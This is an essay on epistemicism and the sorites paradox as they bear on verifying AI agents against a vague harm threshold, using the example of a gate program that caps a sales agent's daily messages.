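# Epistemicism and Harm Thresholds: Verifying Against a Sharp Boundary Nobody Can Know

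## Vague words, harm thresholds and what a formal proof covers

Epistemicism is the view that a vague word, such as "tall" or "harmful", has an exact boundary which nobody can know. On this view, a man begins to count as tall at an exact height, and the vagueness of "tall" is our unavoidable ignorance of that height. *Sorites Paradox* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most philosophers who work on vagueness instead trace it to the meanings of words, and that most of their theories hold that in a range of cases there is no fact about whether the word applies.

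This dispute affects anyone who wants a guarantee that a machine does no harm. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program stays within a limit, but only if someone states the limit exactly. "Harmful" has no stated limit, so someone has to choose a precise one to stand in for the word. Whether that choice is good depends on where harm begins, if it begins at any exact point.

### Borderline cases

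A borderline case is one where competent speakers who know all the measurable facts still cannot tell whether a word applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall. We know his height but still cannot tell whether he is tall.

Ordinary uncertainty can look like vagueness. The article *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. The boy is a relative borderline case if some further method would settle the question, and an absolute borderline case if no possible method would. Only absolute borderline cases make a word vague in the sense that concerns philosophers. It is usually also unclear where the borderline cases start. For example, nobody can name the minute at which twilight,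 the borderline between day and night, begins.

A speaker also cannot remove the borderline cases by announcing a definition. Someone who declares that "child" means anyone under eighteen has not discovered where childhood ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a definition as a departure from the word's ordinary meaning, to be judged by how simple and useful it is, because nobody can establish whether it puts the line in the true place.

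### The message example and the sorites paradox

Suppose a company uses an AI sales agent, a program built on a language model that contacts customers without a person approving each step. The agent may send one customer *n* follow-up messages a day. Sending none is harmless. Sending a hundred is harmful: the customer's phone buzzes every few minutes from morning to night. In between, it is hard to believe that one more message could ever turn a harmless day into a harmful one. That thought is enough to produce a paradox:

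1. Zero messages a day are harmless.
2. For every number *n*, if *n* messages a day are harmless, then *n* + 1 messages a day are harmless.
3. Therefore a hundred messages a day are harmless.

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. It is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for a sorites argument. There must be a series of values on some scale that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last. Daily message counts from 0 to 100 meet all three for "harmless". The argument also works in reverse. If a hundred messages are harmful, and taking away one message can never matter, then zero messages are harmful. "Harmful" clearly has borderline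 cases, and philosophers often use sorites arguments simply to show that a word has them, according to Asgeirsson in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, whose first example concerns moral words.

The argument is valid and its conclusion is false, so the second premise must be false. The logician George Boolos pointed out that such a premise implies more than the small steps that everyone finds plausible. Here it also implies that if zero messages are harmless, then so are a hundred, which nobody would accept. In classical logic, however, rejecting the premise means accepting that some step does not preserve harmlessness, and so there is a number *n* such that *n* messages are harmless and *n* + 1 are harmful.

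A second argument leads to the same conclusion. Sending 100 messages a day is harmful, so there is at least one harmful number from 0 to 100. Any collection of whole numbers that has a member has a smallest member. Call the smallest harmful number *c*. Since zero is harmless, *c* is between 1 and 100. Sending *c* messages a day is harmful and sending *c* − 1 is not, so *c* is the cutoff for "harmful" in the example. Every count below *c* is harmless because *c* is the smallest harmful number. To conclude that every count above *c* is harmful, we must also assume that extra messages never undo the harm of earlier ones, which seems safe for follow-up messages from a sales agent.

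A single scale is a simplification. Whether a day's messages harm a customer depends on what they say, when they arrive, and whether the customer is in debt or has already asked the company to stop. Two threatening messages may do more damage than nine polite ones. Égré notes that multidimensional words like "harm" are vague in an additional way, because it is open which features count and how to weigh them against each other. Sometimes two cases cannot be ranked. If two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, for instance, we may be unable to say which is redder. The example holds everything fixed except the number of messages, so the only doubt is about *c*. Anyone writing a real harm policy would also have to deal with doubt about how to weigh the features.

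### How the main theories treat the middle cases

People disagree about whether to accept the reasoning that led to *c* and how to interpret its conclusion. Suppose that a count in the middle, such as eight, is a borderline case.

- **Epistemicism.** Eight messages a day either are harmful or are not, and nobody can know which. There is such a number as *c*, and it is just as unknowable.
- **Supervaluationism.** There are many acceptable ways of making "harmful" precise, and a sentence is true only if it comes out true on all of them. "Eight messages are harmful" is therefore neither true nor false. "There is a smallest harmful number" is true, though there is no particular number of which it is true that it is the smallest.
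- **Degrees of truth.** "*n* messages are harmful" grows truer as *n* rises, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Each step of the paradox involves a tiny error, and a hundred tiny errors add up to a large one.
- **Contextualism.** What counts as harmful shifts with the context of the speaker, and looking at two neighbouring counts side by side is itself a change of context. Hence the boundary never falls between the two that one is comparing.

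These positions give different answers to someone who asks whether a limit of eight messages is safe. Only the epistemicist says there is a hidden fact that the limit might not match. The case for believing in such a fact needs its own discussion. It is easier to start with what a proof can and cannot establish, because that is much the same whichever theory is true.

### What a formal proof covers

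Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. It requires a description of the system in exact notation, a specification that states the property precisely, and a tool that checks the description against the specification. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls doing this as an undergraduate. The class described a communication protocol, expressed the desired properties in logic, and gave both to a checking program, which returned a run of the protocol that broke the specification. A successful proof shows that no possible run breaks the specification. Testing samples only some runs, so it can reveal errors but cannot rule out further ones.

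For a long time, the obstacle to formal verification was labour. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of code, and its proof of correctness has around 165,000. Language models have changed this, and Donaldson dates the step change to the models of late 2025. These models write proofs that a separate, conventional program checks. Nobody needs to trust the model, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

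Specifications for AI agents usually take the form of temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. One example in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, is the rule **G**(¬*auth* ⇒ ¬*access*). The letter **G** stands for "in every state", and the rule forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not proved its identity. The corresponding rule for the sales agent is

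**G**(*n* ≤ *N*)

where *n* is now the running count of messages to that customer today and *N* is a number that the company has picked.

Proving this is not hard if the agent can send messages only through a small gate program that keeps the count. When the agent asks to send a message, the gate sends it and adds one to the count if the count is below *N*, and otherwise refuses. At midnight the gate resets the count to 0. The property to prove is that the count is always at most *N*. It holds at the start, when the count is 0. The gate sends a message only when the count is below *N*, so sending never takes the count above *N*. A refusal leaves the count unchanged, and the midnight reset returns it to 0. Every event therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of events. This is a proof by induction, and like the sorites argument it has a starting point and a step that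 carries the property along. The step is sound here because the gate blocks message number *N* + 1, whereas the sorites argument has no such block and its steps only seem safe.

*Tether* (2026) applies the method to written policies that govern what agents may do. For each property, a language model tries either to prove that the policy guarantees it over runs of any length, using the proof language Lean, or to find a run that violates it. One property is that secret data never reaches the text the agent works from. For the policy in the paper's benchmark, a theorem establishes that seven safety properties hold after every finite sequence of permitted actions, from every starting state.

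These proofs cover the software around a language model and establish little about the model itself. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. They see a place for formal verification where its object is exact, such as AI-written code or measures that contain an AI system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that an agent's output is also partly random, so its safety is often a matter of probability, while standard temporal logic allows only that a property holds or fails. The gate avoids both problems because it blocks the message after the *N*th whatever the model generates.

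A company can prove that "*n* never exceeds *N*", but it wanted to prove that "the agent never harms the customer", which is harder to write as a formula. If it writes **G**(¬*harmful*(*n*)), the checker needs a definition of *harmful* before there is anything to prove. If the company defines *harmful* as "more than *N*", the proof goes through immediately, but the company has only stipulated a meaning, like the speaker who declared that children are people under eighteen. If the company defines it as "at least *c*" and leaves the value of *c* open, it can prove at most that if *N* is less than *c*, the agent never harms the customer by the number of its messages.

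The whole argument for safety therefore looks like this:

1. In every run, *n* ≤ *N*. (Proved.)
2. *N* < *c*.
3. Therefore, in every run, *n* messages are not harmful.

*N* is a proxy boundary, a precise limit that engineers verify the system against in place of the vague word. The second line is the linking premise that whatever stays within the proxy boundary is not harmful. The proof does not support this premise. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, and advises people to review and test specifications with special care. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. They add that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is difficult to define precisely. A careful reviewer can find most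 mistakes in a specification, such as a count that leaves out text messages, but if epistemicism is true, *N* could be one too high and no review would ever find the error.

### Classifiers

Besides writing limits by hand as numbers of messages, many companies rely on a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort items into classes. Bengio and colleagues mention that chatbot providers commonly pass each reply through a classifier for unsafe text before the user sees it. The classifier first computes a score for the item, which it typically converts into a probability that the item belongs to the class. The label then depends on a threshold. Égré observes that where people set this threshold depends partly on utility, meaning how much they mind each kind of error.

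The sales company could put a classifier in its gate to score the day's messages to a customer, together with the one the agent is about to send, from 0 to 1. The gate would block the new message if the score were above a threshold, say 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block more messages, including more that would have annoyed nobody. Training the classifier on different examples would change the scores, which would move the line even if the threshold stayed the same. The line is sharp, and anyone with access to the system can check which side of it a day's messages fall on. Engineers could prove that no message with a score above 0.7 is sent, but they would still need a linking premise, this time from scores to harm.

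Suppose there is an exact boundary *c* between harmless and harmful message counts, and nobody can know where it is. What has the company verified when it proves that its agent never sends more than *N* messages? Should it set *N* below *c* by some margin, because nobody can know that a count too close to the boundary is harmless? And does a classifier's cutoff have anything to do with *c*, or only with the classifier's training and settings?

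## The view that "harmful" has an exact boundary nobody can know

Supervaluationists and epistemicists agree that there is a smallest harmful number of messages, *c*. Epistemicists also accept bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. If "*n* messages a day are harmful" is true or false for every *n*, then one particular number is the first for which it is true, and we do not know which.

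James Cargile defended this view in 1969 and Roy Sorensen in 1988. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) credits Timothy Williamson with developing it most thoroughly, in his 1994 book *Vagueness*.

### The argument from truth and falsity

Let *u* be someone's utterance of "Eight messages a day are harmful". Williamson's main argument for bivalence uses two principles, which Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, states like this:

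- **(T)** If *u* says that *P*, then *u* is true if and only if *P*.
- **(F)** If *u* says that *P*, then *u* is false if and only if not *P*.

Now suppose that a critic of bivalence takes eight to be a borderline case and concludes that *u* is neither true nor false. The argument runs:

1. It is not the case that either *u* is true or *u* is false. (The critic's claim.)
2. *u* is true if and only if eight messages are harmful. (From T.)
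3. *u* is false if and only if eight messages are not harmful. (From F.)
4. It is not the case that either eight messages are harmful or eight messages are not harmful. (From 1, putting in the equivalents from 2 and 3.)
5. Eight messages are not harmful, and it is not the case that eight messages are not harmful. (From 4, because "not (A or B)" amounts to "not A and not B".)

Line 5 is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, as Pelletier and Stainton (2003) point out in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*. Intuitionistic logic does without the law of excluded middle, the law that for every statement, either it or its negation holds. A critic therefore cannot avoid the contradiction just by giving up that law.

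So far the argument shows only that nobody can consistently deny that *u* is true or false. To prove that *u* is true or false, Williamson needs excluded middle. Either eight messages are harmful or they are not. If they are, *u* is true by (T), and if they are not, *u* is false by (F). In *Bivalence and Determinacy*, Rumfitt finds that an argument of Aristotle's for bivalence also relies on excluded middle and this kind of proof by cases. Rumfitt thinks Aristotle's argument covers only determinate statements, meaning those that say one thing. Supervaluationists can reply that "Eight messages are harmful" does not say one thing, because "harmful" can be made precise in many acceptable ways.

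Much therefore depends on (T) and (F). Williamson's defence of them is that if *u* says that eight messages are harmful, all it takes for *u* to be true is for eight messages to be harmful, and all it takes for *u* to be false is for them not to be.

Wright (1994) shows in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* how a critic can resist. Suppose that *u* has no truth value. Then "*u* is true" is false, because *u* is not true, whereas "eight messages are harmful" is neither true nor false. So the two sides of line 2 do not match. The critic can still accept (T) in a weak sense, on which whenever one side is true, so is the other. But two claims that are equivalent only in this weak sense may not remain equivalent when negated, so line 4 no longer follows. Pelletier and Stainton similarly object that (T) and (F) at full strength already presuppose bivalence.

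Williamson asks how *u* could fail to be true other than by eight messages failing to be harmful. The weak reading of (T) leaves that question unanswered, but it seems consistent, and Wright finds no clear instability in it. The argument therefore does not refute the critic, but it does show that the critic has to accept that "eight messages are harmful" and "it is true that eight messages are harmful" are different claims.

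Wright thinks critics should not have asserted line 1. Two competent people can disagree about a borderline case without either being mistaken, but if *u* were neither true nor false, both would be mistaken. He prefers to say that the matter is open, in a sense consistent with either answer. Someone who takes this view never makes the claim that leads to the contradiction.

Dorr gives a version of the argument that does not mention truth. Eight messages are either harmful or not harmful, and we know neither that they are nor that they are not. So either they are harmful and we do not know it, or they are not harmful and we do not know that, and in both cases we are ignorant of something. This version is harder to resist, because supervaluationists accept excluded middle and have to explain why the conclusion does not describe ignorance.

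Sorensen has a different argument for exact cutoffs. He imagines two identical boys who grow at the same rate, one starting slightly before the other. The boy who starts first should become tall first, so there is a moment when he is tall and the other is not. The cutoff for "tall" then lies between their heights at that moment. We can make the head start, and therefore the difference in height, as small as we like, so the cutoff seems to be exact. Wright replies that starting earlier guarantees finishing earlier only if the end of the process is at least as precise as the beginning. "Has grown" is far more precise than "is tall", so a tiny head start need not make a boy tall any sooner.

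### The appeal of classical logic

Williamson would recommend epistemicism even without a proof of bivalence. He ranks classical logic and semantics far above the alternatives for "simplicity, power, past success, and integration with theories in other domains". He would keep them even if he could find no mistake in philosophical criticisms of them.

Engineers use classical logic too. The proof that the gate program never sends more than *N* messages considers the case where the count is below *N* and the case where it is not. No theorist of vagueness objects to that, because both cases are precise. They disagree only when a proof contains a vague word such as "harmful".

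Supervaluationists also say they keep classical logic for vague words, because every classical law is true on every way of making the words precise. Williamson (2018), building on work by Delia Graff Fara, argues in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* that they lose several standard methods of proof. One is conditional proof, in which we assume *A*, derive *B*, and conclude "if *A*, then *B*". If truth means truth on every way of making "harmful" precise, then from "eight messages are harmful" we can derive "eight messages are definitely harmful". But "if eight messages are harmful, then they are definitely harmful" is not true when eight is a borderline case. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction also fail. Fara found such failures even in languages with no word like "definitely".

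This advantage is small for the sales company, because supervaluationists also accept that its proved limit and the linking premise together imply that the agent never sends a harmful number of messages. They would have trouble only with a more complicated proof, such as one that assumed first that eight messages are harmful, then that they are not, and reached the same conclusion both times.

### How usage is supposed to fix the cutoff

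If "harmful" has a cutoff, something must determine why it falls at one number and not another. Williamson's answer is usage, since there is no natural boundary between eight messages and nine. Words mean what they do because of how people use them, so two communities that used "harmful" in exactly the same way, in the same surroundings, would mean the same thing by it. Philosophers say that meaning supervenes on use. In the message example, the relevant usage would include every time people call some number of messages harmful or harmless, or would if asked. Nobody has a formula for calculating the cutoff from this usage. Williamson does not expect to find one and allows that the way meaning depends on use may be chaotic. He adds that rival theories have no such formula either.

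Suppose that half of all competent speakers would call eight messages harmful, the other half would not, and nothing else favours either side. Williamson holds that "Eight messages are harmful" is then false by default. "Harmful" applies to eight messages only if usage supports applying it strongly enough, and an even split does not. So *c* is greater than eight.

Williamson illustrates the default with an invented word, "dommal". We stipulate only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. Williamson says that cats are then not dommals, though most people would say that we have left this undecided. Wright compares this to a committee that decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a doctorate, and then adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith will not get an interview. Dorr asks about a name such as "Kilimanjaro", which our usage might connect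 equally well with two slightly different candidates for the mountain. If the name refers to just one, falsehood by default does not settle which.

A similar difficulty arises for "harmful" and "harmless". If usage is evenly balanced and falsehood is the default for both words, then eight messages are neither harmful nor harmless. But the sorites argument treats "harmless" as meaning "not harmful", so one word must be basic and the other its negation. If "harmful" is basic, eight messages count as harmless, which favours the company that sends them. If "harmless" is basic, they count as harmful, which favours the customer. It is hard to see what in our usage would determine which word is basic.

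### Slight shifts in usage

If usage fixes the cutoff, a slightly different usage could have fixed it somewhere else. Suppose *c* is nine. If a few more customers had described eight messages a day as harassment, "harmful" might have meant something slightly different, with a cutoff of eight. John Hawthorne named this semantic plasticity. Williamson gives the example of "bald" in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*. In a situation where people used the word very slightly differently, it might have expressed a different property, "bald*", with a slightly more demanding standard. Jack could then have exactly the same hair in both situations, but "Jack is bald" would be true in one and false in the other. Native speakers would not be able to tell the two meanings apart.

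Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin-for-error principle, which says that we know something only if it is also true in all sufficiently similar cases. But some borderline statements could not have been false. If a hundred grains can make a heap, for example, then they can do so in every possible situation. Dorr points out that an ordinary margin-for-error principle cannot explain why we do not know such a truth, because it holds in all similar cases. Williamson therefore considers differences in meaning as well as differences in the facts, such as how much hair someone has. The same sentence could have meant something slightly different and been false. Whether this explains our ignorance is a further question.

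Pelletier and Stainton see a danger here for the epistemicist's favourite argument. If meanings keep changing unnoticed, a word might mean one thing in an argument's premises and something else, milliseconds later, in its conclusion. We would have saved classical logic but could never be sure that we were applying it correctly. An epistemicist can answer that a word's meaning depends on a whole community's practice over a long time, so it will rarely change during an argument. The explanation of our ignorance requires only that the meaning *could* easily have been different.

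### Sorensen's truth-maker gaps

Sorensen agrees that vague words have exact cutoffs but explains our ignorance of them differently. According to him, a borderline statement can be true even though nothing in the world makes it true. He calls this a truth-maker gap. The statement that a customer received a hundred messages has a truth-maker, namely the messages on her phone. If "Eight messages are harmful" is true without a truth-maker, then even someone who knew every customer's reaction and how every speaker uses "harmful" would have no basis for judging it true.

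Sorensen also criticised Williamson's use of margins for error. In *Knowledge within the margin for error*, Williamson (2007) replies that Sorensen has misidentified the relevant margin-for-error principles, and he criticises truth-maker gaps in turn. Such gaps fit badly with the rest of Williamson's view, because he holds that usage and surroundings determine whatever facts there are about what a word refers to. If usage puts the cutoff at nine, then that usage and the number of messages are enough to make "Eight messages are harmful" false, so there is no gap. Sorensen does not have to explain how usage could set the cutoff at nine, but he has to accept truths that depend on nothing at all, which many people will find harder to believe than a complicated effect of usage.

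### Watson's version without a single cutoff

Philosophers normally assume that the word fits each case in a sorites series no better than it fits the one before. If a man counts as bald, for example, a man with less hair does too. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps bivalence but drops this assumption. He thinks that every borderline statement is true or false, but that the true and false ones are mixed together throughout the grey zone.

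Watson illustrates this with a wall that fades from black on the left to white on the right. The middle looks grey from a distance, but it is made entirely of black and white dots from an old dot-matrix printer. No point on the wall has only black to its left and only white to its right. He then imagines a printer with infinitely small dots, so that between any two points in the grey region there are infinitely many dots of both colours. Someone who throws a dart at the middle cannot know whether it will hit black or white, though she can be confident of hitting black if she aims near the left edge.

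Watson also argues that if meaning depends on use, we should expect an erratic boundary, because people apply vague words erratically in borderline cases. He asks us to imagine a jury of ideally competent speakers who hear all the details of a case. Under his rule, a statement about the case is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. Williamson's default is the opposite. When opinion is divided over eight messages, Watson's rule makes "Eight messages are harmful" true, and Williamson's makes it false.

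Applied to daily message counts, Watson's view would have the peculiar result that a number could be harmless even though a smaller one is harmful. There would still be a smallest harmful number, because message counts are whole numbers, unlike points on a continuous wall. Suppose that six and eight messages are harmful and seven are not. A company might set its limit at seven and be right that seven messages are harmless, while its agent harmed people by sending six. To be safe, the company would have to set its limit below the smallest harmful number.

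It is hard to believe that six messages could be harmful and seven harmless if nothing else changed. Watson's view has some support, because most vague words depend on several features. For example, a man with more hair than another may still be balder if his hair is badly distributed. But this does not help in the message example, where only the number varies. People's judgements about borderline cases are also inconsistent, which is good evidence that usage is erratic. It is weaker evidence that the facts about harm are equally erratic, since we could also conclude that erratic usage does not settle borderline cases at all.

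### Can patchy usage select one exact point?

The most common objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems able to fix an exact cutoff for a vague word. Wright asks what in our intentions, our practices or the causes of our using the word "tall" could put its cutoff at exactly 5 feet 10 13/31 inches. He grants that nobody has a complete theory of reference, but he complains that epistemicists cannot even begin to describe how their hidden cutoffs come about. Saying that meaning supervenes on use does not help much. Rosanna Keefe, a supervaluationist, compares it to the rule that identical exam scripts must get the same mark. The rule is correct, but we cannot work out the pass mark from it.

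Epistemicists sometimes compare vague words to the word "water". People used that word before anyone knew water's chemical composition, so they did not know exactly what they were referring to. Wright thinks the comparison fails because people who say "water" mean to talk about a substance whose nature they can leave others to discover, while someone who asks you to stand "roughly here" is not leaving the edges of the area for anyone to discover. Epistemicists still have to say that the request has exact edges, and that the speaker has an exact intention without knowing what would satisfy it.

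MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, also argues from communication. A speaker who asserts something intends her hearers to recognise what she is asserting. MacFarlane describes a table with eleven apples from 52 to 92 millimetres across. A speaker can ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", treating several as large. Both requests are acceptable, so any cutoff for "large" would have to depend on the speaker's purposes at the time. But speakers hardly ever have an exact cutoff in mind, and hearers cannot recognise an intention the speaker does not have.

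MacFarlane concedes that epistemicists have a good reply to most of their critics, because the best-known alternatives also have boundaries that nobody can find. If some sentences are neither true nor false, there is still a first number of messages for which "harmful" is true. If truth comes in degrees, there is still a first number for which "harmful" is true to degree 1. Someone who has to accept hidden boundaries anyway might as well keep the simpler logic.

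On MacFarlane's own proposal, people in a conversation agree only on constraints, for example that thirty messages a day are harmful and three are not. They may narrow the range as they go on talking, but there is no fact about where the cutoff lies within it. The epistemicist's reply does not address this alternative. But MacFarlane's argument works best for words whose standards change from one conversation to the next. He allows that hearers can grasp a cutoff simply as "the cutoff for 'tall'" if the standard stays the same. An epistemicist could say that "harmful" has a fairly stable standard in a written policy that thousands of people read and apply.

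This shows that nobody can explain how usage would fix an exact point, but it doesn't prove that usage fails to fix one. Wright himself says that if the arguments for exact cutoffs had succeeded, we would have to look for a theory of reference that allowed them. Our use of "harmful" gives no independent sign of an exact cutoff, so the case for *c* rests mainly on (T), (F) and the value of classical logic.

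### Experiments on where people put the boundary

Williamson also helped to test the view on ordinary speakers. *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, 1999) reports on questionnaires given to students at Italian universities, 652 of them according to *The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier). One group of 320 students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall". The other 332 gave the greatest height that makes it false. The questionnaires asked similar questions about other words, such as "old" for people and "long" for films.

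The two groups left a gap between their answers. In one study, students on average said that "tall" became true at 179.6 centimetres and stopped being false at 164.1. Another study used precise descriptions whose boundaries the students did not know, such as "at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians", and the answers again left a gap, from 150.5 to 171.5 centimetres. Bonini and colleagues concluded that people think of vague words the same way they think of precise words with unknown boundaries. In both cases people would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so they avoid applying it close to the boundary.

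Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found a fault in the questions. The instructions asked for the smallest height that makes a man "tall", but the sentence students had to complete asked only for a height at or above which any man can truly be called "tall". Someone who thinks that tallness begins at 170 cm can truthfully write 180 or even 200. The gap might therefore come from the wording. They gave 713 Canadian students either the original questions in English or reworded ones that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. Each pair in the table gives the average smallest value for "true", followed by the average greatest value for "false".

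| Word | Bonini and colleagues | Serchuk and colleagues, original wording | Serchuk and colleagues, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tall" (cm) | 179.6 / 164.1 | 182.5 / 177.3 | 166.9 / 173.5 |
| "old" (years) | 76.6 / 62.3 | 58.6 / 52.3 | 38.7 / 43.7 |
| "long" film (minutes) | 165.2 / 122.0 | 144.5 / 124.1 | 99.4 / 106.6 |

With the new wording, the gaps disappeared. For "tall" the two answers overlapped, and for "old" and "long" there was no statistically significant difference. The reworded results are not very reliable either. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 68 centimetres in one of the groups asked about "tall", so some students must have written absurd heights. Serchuk and colleagues do not think such experiments can support any theory of vagueness. They also note that asking for "the smallest height" assumes there is one, and that a convinced epistemicist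 should leave the answer blank.

Even the original gap would not have favoured epistemicism over its rivals. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that supervaluationists, who think "tall" is neither true nor false of men in the middle, would predict it too. In their own study, 76 students looked at a picture of five men of different heights and marked statements as true, false or "can't tell". For the man who was 5 feet 11 inches, 44.7% marked "tall" as false, but only 25.0% marked "not tall" as true. 67.1% marked "not tall" as false, but only 46.1% marked "tall" as true. Fewer than one in ten chose "can't tell" for either statement. We might have expected more students to choose it if they had thought there was a fact they did not know.

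These experiments test what people believe or assume when they use vague words, and people could be wrong about whether "tall" has a hidden boundary. The experiments also show how much a small change in a question can affect the answers. A company that surveyed its customers to find the smallest harmful number of messages would learn how they answered that particular question, but it could not assume that their average answer was *c*.

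## Margin-for-error models: how much can be known near a hidden boundary

If "harmful" has a cutoff, epistemicists must explain why nobody can find it. Williamson's explanation starts from a simpler kind of ignorance. *Inexact knowledge 2.0* (Dutant and Rosenkranz 2019) illustrates it with an example from Williamson, in which you look across a room at an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions. If the hand is at position 20, you can see that it is not at 50, but you cannot see that it is not at 19. Your knowledge is inexact, because you know roughly where the hand is but not its exact position.

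Suppose the hand is at 20 and you guess anyway that it is not at 19. You are right, but only by luck, because you could easily have made the same guess with the hand at 19. Your guess is therefore not knowledge under the margin-for-error principle, which requires a belief to be true in similar cases too. For the clock, those are cases where the hand is in a nearby position. If positions up to five away count as nearby, the most you can know when the hand is at 20 is that it is somewhere from 15 to 25.

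With a vague word, the similar cases are those where the word has a slightly different meaning that it could easily have had. Dorr's version of the principle covers these cases. If you know something through a particular judgement, then in every sufficiently similar situation where you make that judgement, you judge something true. Suppose you correctly judge that 30 messages a day are harmless. If the cutoff for "harmful" could easily have been 30, you could easily have made the same judgement and been wrong.

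Williamson uses "definitely" for truths that this obstacle does not prevent us from knowing. A definite truth can still be unknown for an ordinary reason, such as that nobody has counted the messages. Definiteness also depends on the words we choose. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub. It is definite that all furze is furze, but Williamson thinks it is not definite that all furze is gorse, since people could easily have used one word slightly more broadly than the other. In the message example, "harmless" is short for "not harmful", so their meanings cannot differ in this way.

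### A fixed margin around the cutoff

Suppose the cutoff *c* is 31, so 30 messages a day are harmless and 31 are harmful. The people in the example cannot know this, but we stipulate it to work out what they can know.

The model contains a set of points, and each point is an exact meaning that the language could have. Mahtani (2008), in *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, explains that the facts about the world are the same at every point and only the meanings vary. In the message example we can label each point with the cutoff that "harmful" has there. At point *x*, *n* messages are harmless if *n* is less than *x*, and harmful otherwise. In a fixed-margin model, a single number *m* gives the width of the margin at every point:

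"Definitely *p*" is true at point *x* if and only if *p* is true at every point from *x* − *m* to *x* + *m*.

Let *m* be 5. The points that matter at 31 are then 26 to 36. "25 messages are harmless" is true at all of them, so 25 messages are definitely harmless. "26 messages are harmless" is false at point 26, so 26 messages are not definitely harmless, although they are harmless. The smallest definitely harmful number is 36. The ten counts from 26 to 35 are borderline. Five are harmless and five are harmful, and nobody can know which.

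Nobody can therefore know which harmless count is the last. If some number *n* were definitely the last harmless count, it would be the last at point 31 and also at point 32, which is within the margin. But the last harmless count is 30 at point 31 and 31 at point 32, so no number fits both. The same reasoning works for any cutoff and any margin of at least one message. It is still definitely true that there is a last harmless count, because this is true at every point, and epistemicists want both results.

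The proof assumes that neighbouring points count as similar. If *m* = 0, each point would be similar only to itself, and vagueness would not prevent anyone from knowing the cutoff. The argument therefore depends on whether possible meanings of "harmful" limit what we know as nearby positions of the clock hand do.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

At point 31, 23 messages are definitely harmless, but not definitely definitely harmless. This is because point 26 is one of the points that matter at 31, and 23 messages are not definitely harmless there. The points that matter at 26 are those from 21 to 31, and 23 messages are harmful at 21, 22 and 23. The highest count that is definitely definitely harmless at point 31 is 20.

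Each further "definitely" removes another five message counts from each side. After *j* of them, the remaining harmless counts go up to 30 − 5*j*, and the remaining harmful counts start at 31 + 5*j*.

| Number of "definitely"s | Harmless up to | Harmful from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 31 |
| 1 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 41 |
| 3 | 15 | 46 |
| 6 | 0 | 61 |
| 7 | no count | 66 |

So a person can know that 23 messages are harmless without being able to know that she knows it. Philosophers call the opposite view the KK principle: whoever knows something knows that they know it. Williamson has a general argument against it, which Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets out with the example of Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight and is looking at a tree 100 inches tall. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, and he knows that his estimates can be an inch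 out. With the KK principle, he could reason his way up one inch at a time until he "knew" that the tree was not 100 inches tall. In the message example the argument goes like this:

1. The company knows that zero messages are harmless.
2. For every *n*, the company knows that if it knows that *n* messages are harmless, then *n* + 1 messages are harmless. (It knows that there is a margin of at least one.)
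3. If the company knows something, it knows that it knows it. (The KK principle.)
4. The company knows that it knows that zero messages are harmless. (From 1 and 3.)
5. The company knows that one message is harmless. (From 2 and 4, if the company draws the conclusion.)
6. By repeating these steps, the company comes to know that a hundred messages are harmless.

A hundred messages are harmful, so nobody can know that they are harmless, and one of the premises must be false. Williamson rejects the third premise. The argument resembles the sorites paradox, but Dutant notes that it does not depend on any vagueness in the word "knows". Each step follows from premises about what the company knows, and would still follow if "knows" had an exact meaning.

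The gap between knowing and knowing that one knows can be large. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) describes people who know something even though it is almost certain, on their own evidence, that they do not know it. The message example contains a mild case. If the cutoff is at point 31, people can know that it is from 26 to 36. If it is at 32, the most they can know is that it is from 27 to 37, and the range shifts in the same way for every other cutoff. If the eleven cutoffs from 26 to 36 are equally likely on their evidence, the probability that they know the cutoff is from 26 to 36 is only 1 in 11. A wider margin would lower that probability.

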